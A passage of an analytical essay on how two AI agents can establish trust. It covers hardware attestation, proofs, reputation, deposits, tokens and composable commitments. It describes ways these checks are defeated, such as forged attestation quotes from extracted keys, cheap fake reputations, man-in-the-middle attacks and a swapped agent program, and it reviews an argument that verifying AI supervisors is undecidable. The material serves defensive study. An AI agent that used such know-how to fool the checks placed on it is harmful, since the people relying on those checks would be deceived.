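| Timed memory test | Execution, during the test | An exact hardware specification, an honest verifier close by, no outside help | B's owner, by adding hardware | No |
| Opening devices at random | Execution | A can recognise a rigged device; somebody guards the chosen one | B's owner, who supplies the devices | With a probability that A can calculate |
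| Joint construction | Identity and execution | The parts, and the cameras that watch the work | The makers of the parts | No |
| Reputation | Behaviour, judging by the past | Lasting names, honest raters, B's interest in future business | Anyone who can cheaply buy ratings or names | Rarely |
| Deposit | Behaviour, through incentives | The judge, the ledger, the value of the coin | The judge, the ledger's operators, the coin's issuer | No |

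None of these schemes is enough on its own to answer all three questions. Many breaks would go unnoticed because a root of trust is by definition a component whose misbehaviour nothing else would detect.

In the exchange with B, A at least finds out afterwards that the attestation was broken, because it receives junk instead of credits. If A had given B's machine a secret to keep, A might never find out.

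### How published comparisons divide the schemes

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts schemes by the kind of evidence an agent offers. A brief is a signed credential, usually from a third party, and a claim is the agent's description of itself. Proof covers signatures, cryptographic proofs and attestations. Stake is a deposit, and reputation is a record of feedback. Constraint means limiting what an agent can do, for example by running it in a sandbox with few permissions.

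The paper concludes that no single scheme is enough and proposes four tiers. An agent that only reads public data can rely on claims and briefs. Actions with serious consequences need proofs, plus a deposit or insurance that matches the worst possible loss, and life-critical actions also need human oversight. Reputation may help rank candidates but should never replace a proof.

Constraint reduces how much depends on the answers to the three questions, but it isn't in the table above because it answers none of them. For example, A could send its dataset in a hundred parts and wait for a hundredth of the credits after each, so that B could steal only one part. As Hu and Rong put it, constraint shifts trust from the agent to the framework that enforces the limits.

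Hu and Rong's proof category includes both attestations and proofs of inference, which differ in a way that matters a great deal to A. B's owner can forge an attestation using a key from a server in the owner's office, but physical access to a server doesn't help anyone forge a proof of inference. Hu and Rong mention side channels and supply-chain tampering as risks of attested hardware. Their paper is dated eight days after TEE.fail became public and doesn't discuss that attack.

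They also compare designs rather than what agents can use today. They credit ERC-8004 with combining reputation, deposits and proofs, and the text of the Ethereum standard does offer developers all three. But deposits and proofs go through the validation registry, which Xiong and colleagues could not confirm was deployed on any main network as of May 2026.

Xia and colleagues rate designs on five scales: verifiability, minimality of trust, expressiveness, composability and maturity. In their formal model, one function accepts or rejects an agent's transaction based on a cryptographic proof, a result that others may still challenge, an attestation, or nothing at all. This makes designs easy to compare, but A also needs to know which parties it would be trusting, because relying on one party that B's owner can bribe is worse than relying on three that B's owner can't.

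*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, the public record of an agent's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that depends on the task. A's one-third threshold in the exchange with B is trust in this sense. It would rise if A had more to lose, even if B's record stayed the same.

### Whether one scheme can supply what another lacks

One scheme reduces to another if the second can provide everything the first does without any further primitive assumption. A complete reduction would let A remove a row from the table.

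DUPOC, the proof-based handshake, assumes that A has B's true source code. Attestation can confirm that the source B sends is the one B runs, but this replaces one assumption with several about a chip and its surroundings. A still has to assume that the proof system is sound and the checker is correct, because attestation can't establish either.

Attestation also depends on proofs, or at least on careful reading of code. *Understanding Attestation* notes that if the code of a program in a TEE faithfully implements the agreed protocol, the program will use its private key only as that protocol allows. The quote doesn't establish that the implementation is faithful, so somebody has to establish that from the code.

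Proofs about the hardware are possible too. Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, modelled an idealised TEE and gave machine-checked proofs that it protects programs and measures them correctly. They then proved that Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor match the model under certain assumptions about the attacker. Such proofs can expose mistakes in a design, but they can't show that the chip in B's machine follows the design or that nobody has attached a device to its memory.

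Attestation also needs honest manufacturers and site operators, and they stay honest mostly because of reputation and law. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9, a player who cheats gains 2 points now and loses future points worth 18 if the others find out. So honesty is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 2/18, or one in nine. A chip manufacturer has much more to lose than it could gain from one forged quote, so a far smaller chance is enough to deter it. But a quote forged with a genuine key looks like any other, so the chance of discovery may be very small.

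Reputation also affects only motives. In the 2025 attacks, researchers extracted the keys with cheap equipment, and no manufacturer or site operator had to cheat. A government could also order a manufacturer to forge a quote and keep it secret, and then the law would work against A.

Reputation, in turn, needs names that last and that are costly to replace. There are three obvious ways to supply them:

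- **Keys** show that today's agent holds the same key as yesterday's. But anyone can generate a thousand keys for nothing, so keys make a name lasting without making it costly.
- **Fees and deposits** make new names costly, but A then has to trust a ledger and, for deposits, a judge.
- **Attested hardware** could limit each processor to one name. This is expensive for a cheat who has to buy processors, but not for one who can rent them for cents an hour, as Jin and colleagues did.

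If A also uses measurements to tell whether the program behind a name has changed, A's judgement of B's reputation depends on the manufacturer as well.

The closest thing to a real replacement is a proof of inference combined with a smart contract. Suppose a contract holds B's credits and releases them only when it receives a valid proof that B's committed model answered "cooperate" to the agreed input. A then relies on the ledger, the contract's code and the cryptography, and doesn't need to know what else B's machine runs or who made its chips. FlashProve's proofs are probably too large for this, so the contract would need a more compact kind. The combination replaces attestation only for releasing the credits. An attested machine can also keep A's data secret from the people who run it, which a proof of inference can't do because whoever runs the model has to read its input.

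### Is the circle vicious?

These dependencies seem to form a circle. Proofs about B's program need attested source code, attestation needs reputable manufacturers, reputation needs lasting names, and attested hardware is one way to provide lasting names.

The argument that the circle is vicious starts by supposing that everything A knows comes from inside it. An adversary who controls all of A's communications could then build a second circle, in which a fake manufacturer certifies fake hardware, the hardware holds the keys of fake agents, and the agents vouch for each other and the manufacturer. Every check that succeeds in the honest circle also succeeds in the fake one, so passing the checks gives A no reason to think it is in the honest one. Cheng and Friedman's proof about reputation functions also relies on copying a whole network.

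On the other side, the dependencies look circular only because we use words like "reputation" for different things. B's reputation may depend on a key inside an Intel chip, but Intel's reputation as a company doesn't depend on B or on any key in a TEE. It depends on factories, courts, journalists and decades of sales, which would all be very hard to fake.

Individually weak sources can also support each other. Suppose A thinks B is 50% likely to be honest, and consults sources that are right 60% of the time. One favourable report raises A's confidence to 60%, two raise it to 69%, and ten raise it to 98%. But this works only if the sources make their mistakes independently. If nine of the ten copy the first, A should stay at 60%. And if each source is right only half of the time, any number of favourable reports leaves A at 50%.

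Agreement between schemes can amplify confidence that A already has, but can't create it. A needs a reason to find each scheme somewhat credible that doesn't depend on the other schemes, such as a manufacturer's key that A's owner obtained in person or A's own past dealings. Large chip manufacturers have plenty of such support. The ERC-8004 registries had very little in the first half of 2026, because names and ratings cost almost nothing. For an agent that knew only what those registries contained, agreement between schemes gave almost no grounds for confidence.

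### Sealed envelopes without a set-up

Cryptographers have proved several theorems about starting with nothing already trusted. The best known concerns commitments. In a commitment, one party fixes a value that the other can't read yet, and can later reveal the value but not change it. The hashed digits that a host and an inspector exchange before choosing a device are commitments in this sense, which is different from committing to cooperate.

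An envelope that is secure by itself may fail when other exchanges run alongside it. Suppose B takes part in two draws at once, receiving A's sealed digit in one and passing it to agent C as its own in the other. When A opens the envelope, B forwards the opening too, and C accepts a digit that B never chose.

In *Universally Composable Commitments*, Canetti and Fischlin look for commitments that stay secure when run alongside any other protocols. They compare a real protocol with an ideal one in which an honest third party holds the committed value. For every attack on the real protocol, there must be a simulator, a program that produces the same effects in the ideal one. An outsider must be unable to tell the two apart, even if it supplies all the inputs and communicates with the attacker throughout.

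They prove that no protocol achieves this if only the two parties take part, there is no set-up, and the protocol has a real chance of finishing when both are honest. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the outsider secretly picks a bit, 0 or 1, and writes the messages an honest committer would send for it. A dishonest committer merely passes these messages on.
2. The simulator has to put the right bit into the ideal envelope, so it must be able to work out the bit from the messages alone.
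3. A dishonest receiver can then run the same simulator on the messages of an honest committer.
4. The receiver learns the bit before the committer opens the envelope, so the envelope never hid it.

A set-up assumption is something that the parties share or trust before the protocol begins. One example is a common reference string, a public string drawn at random in an agreed way. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Canetti and Fischlin use such a string to build commitments that meet their definition. The simulator can choose the string and keep a secret about it that opens envelopes, but a dishonest receiver doesn't have this secret and so can't open them. In a real system, whoever generates the string could keep the secret, so both parties must trust its source. The two parties can also do without a string if other computers help them and most of the participants are honest. According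 to Kidron and Lindell (2010), either a trusted set-up or an honest majority is enough to compute any function with this level of security.

The theorem rules out one very strong guarantee, but A and B may still be able to use sealed digits, because a protocol without that guarantee may be safe enough for a particular use. Canetti, Lin and Pass, in *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions*, constructed general protocols that need only authenticated communication. They did this by changing the definition of security to one that can be met without further set-up and still holds when protocols run side by side.

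### Strangers on an open network

The "no set-up" model in Canetti and Fischlin's theorem still assumes that each party has a unique identity and channels on which nobody can alter a message. When a stranger contacts A over the internet, A has neither.

Barak, Canetti and colleagues (2005), in *Secure Computation Without Authentication*, asked what remains possible without authenticated channels. An attacker in the middle can always pretend to be B when talking to A, and A when talking to B. Nothing can prevent this, because A cannot tell the attacker from B.

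Barak and colleagues prove that, for any function computers can feasibly evaluate, a protocol without any set-up can limit the attacker to either passing on the messages faithfully or holding separate conversations with separate groups. The proof assumes that some standard cryptographic tools exist, that the protocol runs alone, and that the attacker chooses in advance which parties to corrupt. The result holds however many parties are corrupt, but the protocol doesn't guarantee fairness, so a dishonest party may stop as soon as it has its own result.

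In the protocol, each party first generates a signing key and sends the public half to the others. It then signs the full list of public keys it has received. If the attacker has replaced a key, the lists differ, and the honest parties on either side of the replacement can't end up in the same conversation. Parties with the same list use their keys to protect everything that follows.

A therefore learns that it is dealing with the same party throughout the session, but not who that party is. A common reference string doesn't help, because it gives nobody a way to prove who they are. Two agents can create a protected channel with no prior setup, but if A wants to deal with B in particular, it needs a key on file or some other identifying mark from outside the session. The theorem also doesn't cover the execution question. Even if A is talking to B, B's owner may have swapped B's program before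 the conversation began.

### Tamper-proof tokens

A common reference string normally requires both sides to trust whoever generated it. Katz, in *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware*, replaces this shared trust with a physical assumption. Each party puts a program into a small sealed device, called a token, and gives it to the other. With standard cryptographic assumptions, this is enough for commitments that meet Canetti and Fischlin's definition, and hence for two parties to compute any function jointly. The theorem covers attackers who choose in advance which parties to corrupt, and it requires four things of the tokens:

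- The party that makes a token knows what program is inside.
- The party that receives it can give it inputs and see its outputs, but learns nothing else about the program.
- The token has its own source of random numbers, which the recipient can't influence.
- The maker can't send the token any messages after handing it over.

In this scheme, A only needs its own token not to leak secrets while B holds it. A doesn't have to trust the manufacturer of B's token, and can buy its own from any company without B's approval. Hardware attestation, by contrast, requires A to trust the chip in B's machine, so tokens are attractive to rivals who can't agree on a manufacturer.

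Katz also argues that bad hardware is easier to expose than a bad reference string. An independent laboratory can show that a company's tokens aren't tamper-proof, as university researchers did with server chips in 2025, but a string can look random even if its maker kept the secret that breaks it.

A hardware token is useless as a set-up if it can exchange messages freely with its maker, as Dowsley, Müller-Quade and Nilges (2015) note in *Weakening the Isolation Assumption of Tamper-proof Hardware Tokens*. If messages can travel in only one direction, some protocols still work. A token that can send messages to its maker but not receive them still allows commitments that are secure against unlimited computing power, but not equally secure oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of two values without the sender learning which. Damgaard, Nielsen and Wichs (2007), in *Universally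 Composable Multiparty Computation with Partially Isolated Parties*, likewise show that partial isolation can be enough. To isolate B's token, A would have to keep it where no radio signal or network connection could reach it.

In *Composable security in the tamper-proof hardware model under minimal complexity*, Hazay, Polychroniadou and Venkitasubramaniam found that Katz's model doesn't fully describe tokens that many protocols use at once, and proposed a revised model.

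Tokens let A and B compute a joint result, such as a verdict on whether to trade, without showing each other their inputs. The tokens don't reveal what B's main machine runs, and they can't make B's owner act on the verdict.

### When only one side has an attested processor

Modern TEEs do what Katz's tokens do and also sign statements about the programs they run. Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal abstractions for attested execution secure processors*, analysed an idealised version that nobody can break into. If both parties have such a processor, they can jointly compute any function securely, even while other protocols are running. If only one party has a processor, this is impossible in general without additional set-up.

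One obstacle is that the recipient of a quote can show it to others as evidence. If only B has a processor, a quote from the conversation can prove to outsiders that B took part. The ideal third party in the definition never provides such evidence, so no simulator can reproduce it. If both parties have processors, either could have produced the quote, so it no longer proves that B took part.

Ordinary attestation is still useful to an agent without a TEE, since A can check B's quote and learn which program B's machine loaded. The theorem concerns a much stricter goal, the joint computation of arbitrary functions without side effects. Its positive result assumes unbreakable processors, so it doesn't apply if B's owner has extracted a signing key.

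Pass and colleagues also studied fairness, which bears on the problem of the last message in the exchange between A and B. They proved that fairness is impossible in general unless the processors have trusted clocks, and possible for two parties if both processors have them. Roughly, each processor holds its owner's result until a countdown ends. The countdowns start very high, and the two processors take turns halving their own. If B's owner cuts the connection when B's countdown stands at one hour, A's stands at two hours at most, and A's processor will release the result when that time runs out, without any further message. This can work in the exchange only if the credits are a code that A's processor can already hold and neither owner can tamper with a clock.

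### An undecidability argument about verifying the verifier

All these theorems are about protocols between parties who don't trust each other. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the regress of verifiers has a deeper cause, a single undecidability result that recurs at every level.

The argument extends Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves by applying it to the property of keeping the same safety status after a rewrite. Let P be a safety property of what a program computes, and suppose a fixed rule turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if the rule makes some safe programs unsafe (and meets a few technical conditions), no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have P if and only if the current one does.

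He then imagines a tower in which a second AI supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on. He argues that a supervisor able to judge a general AI must itself be general and able to rewrite itself, so the same theorem applies to the supervisor. Adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level, so a tower of finite height always has an uncertified supervisor at the top.

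He is right about towers built from systems equally hard to analyse. If A can't predict what B's language model will do, A gains little certainty by asking another model it can't predict either. But he goes too far in treating this as a limit on all verification.

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program, but a particular program's behaviour may still be provable. For example, cooperation is undecidable in general by Rice's theorem, yet two copies of DUPOC cooperate because each can find a proof that the other cooperates. So in Gumbau Mezquita's proof, the claim that each supervisor's reliability is undecidable doesn't follow from the claim that no algorithm handles all supervisors.

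A checker also doesn't need to be as general as the system it checks. Someone who couldn't solve a hard puzzle can often confirm a solution in minutes, and a small program can confirm a long proof that a far more capable system found. Proof checkers such as con-leche don't rewrite themselves, so the result about self-modification doesn't apply to them.

The paper's answer is that weaker verifiers cannot detect some of what they check for. It models such a verifier as a tester that sees the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, so a cheating system can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a problem for testing, but a proof checker examines an argument about the program's code that covers every possible input. If the program misbehaves on any input, a sound proof system contains no proof of good behaviour for the checker to accept.

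Gumbau Mezquita also dismisses verifiers that sometimes reject safe systems, arguing that they add no reason for trust. DUPOC is such a verifier, and rejecting some honest partners doesn't make its acceptances less reliable.

Later in the paper, he concedes much of this. He accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked, at least in principle, and that an AI could attach a proof of safety to each action, though it would have to give up some safe actions because their safety is too hard to prove. He also notes that his theorem may not apply if an AI can change itself only in a few permitted ways. One example would be an AI with a short, fixed gatekeeper that loads a new version only after checking a proof about it. The gatekeeper would reject many improvements, but it could preserve the safety property through every change it allowed.

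The regress arises because A has to find out which program B's machine runs. Even if A had a device that correctly predicted what any program would do, including in cases where the question is undecidable, it would still need a manufacturer's key, a guarded building or some other starting point to establish which program that is.

### Two checks and one shared flaw

If A must rely on starting points it can't check, it can at least use more than one. Suppose B's credits move only if two copies of a short release program both sign, one on an Intel machine and one on an AMD machine. A checks a quote from each. Suppose also that each check wrongly accepts 1% of impostors.

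If the two checks fail independently, both accept the same impostor with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 0.2% chance that both have a flaw in common that lets any impostor through. The probability that both fail becomes

0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0021, or about 0.21%.

After two checks, A's remaining risk is 0.21%, and the shared flaw accounts for about 95% of it. Because of the flaw, the second check reduces A's risk by a factor of about five instead of a hundred. A third check with the same flaw would only lower the risk to 0.20%, so A would do much better with a check that doesn't share the flaw.

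Whether 0.21% is low enough depends on how many impostors there are. Where new names are nearly free, there may be 999 impostors for every honest agent. If honest agents always pass, an agent that passes is honest with the following probability:

| Checks | Impostors who pass, per honest agent | Chance that an agent that passes is honest |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 10 | 9% |
| Two, independent | about 0.1 | 91% |
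| Two, with the shared flaw | about 2.1 | 32% |

A should cooperate only if this chance is above one third. The chance is well above that if the checks are independent, but the shared flaw lowers it to just below one third.

An average of two impostors per thousand also doesn't show when the failures happen. Because a flaw in a chip design is either there or not, most likely almost no impostors will get past A's checks for years, and then somebody will find the flaw and every impostor who knows about it will get through. A long record without failures is therefore weak evidence that the checks have nothing in common.

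### What makes roots independent

Probabilities describe accidents better than attacks, because a cheat can search for a separate flaw in each check, like the two that let Kumar's disproof past Lean's kernel and an old copy of nanoda. For attacks, it is more useful to add up the costs. Suppose forging either quote costs B's owner 1.5 points and a successful impostor gains 2. If A checks one quote, cheating earns half a point. If A checks two and each needs its own attack, forging both costs 3 points and cheating loses 1 point. If one attack works on both, the cost is 1.5 points again and cheating still earns half a point.

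Two roots are independent to the extent that no one person, part or mistake can break both. Using separate manufacturers helps but is not enough, since TEE.fail exploited the same weakness in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption. Two machines in one building have the same guards. Two uncompromised chips can measure the same wrong program, and A may accept it if both reference values came from one careless reviewer. Two companies that answer to the same government may receive the same secret order.

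Roots of different kinds share fewer weaknesses. A device on a memory connection can't break a hash function, and a flaw in a hash-based proof system doesn't give an attacker access to a data centre. A could therefore combine an attestation with a proof of inference and a deposit, as long as all three protect the same step of the exchange. If the attestation covers the release program while the proof covers only the model's advice, the two don't back each other up, because a cheat may need to break only one of them.

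A can also make a coordinated attack harder by choosing the site late, as in Wheeler's test for corrupted compilers. If A chooses at random from ten acceptable sites after B's owner has submitted the release program, the owner has to corrupt most of the sites in advance to have a good chance of succeeding.

Every check that A can make depends on A's own computer, which reads the quotes, verifies the proofs and looks up the ratings, and on A's owner, who decides which program counts as acceptable. If somebody has tampered with that computer, or the owner has approved the wrong program, all the checks can succeed, however different their roots are.
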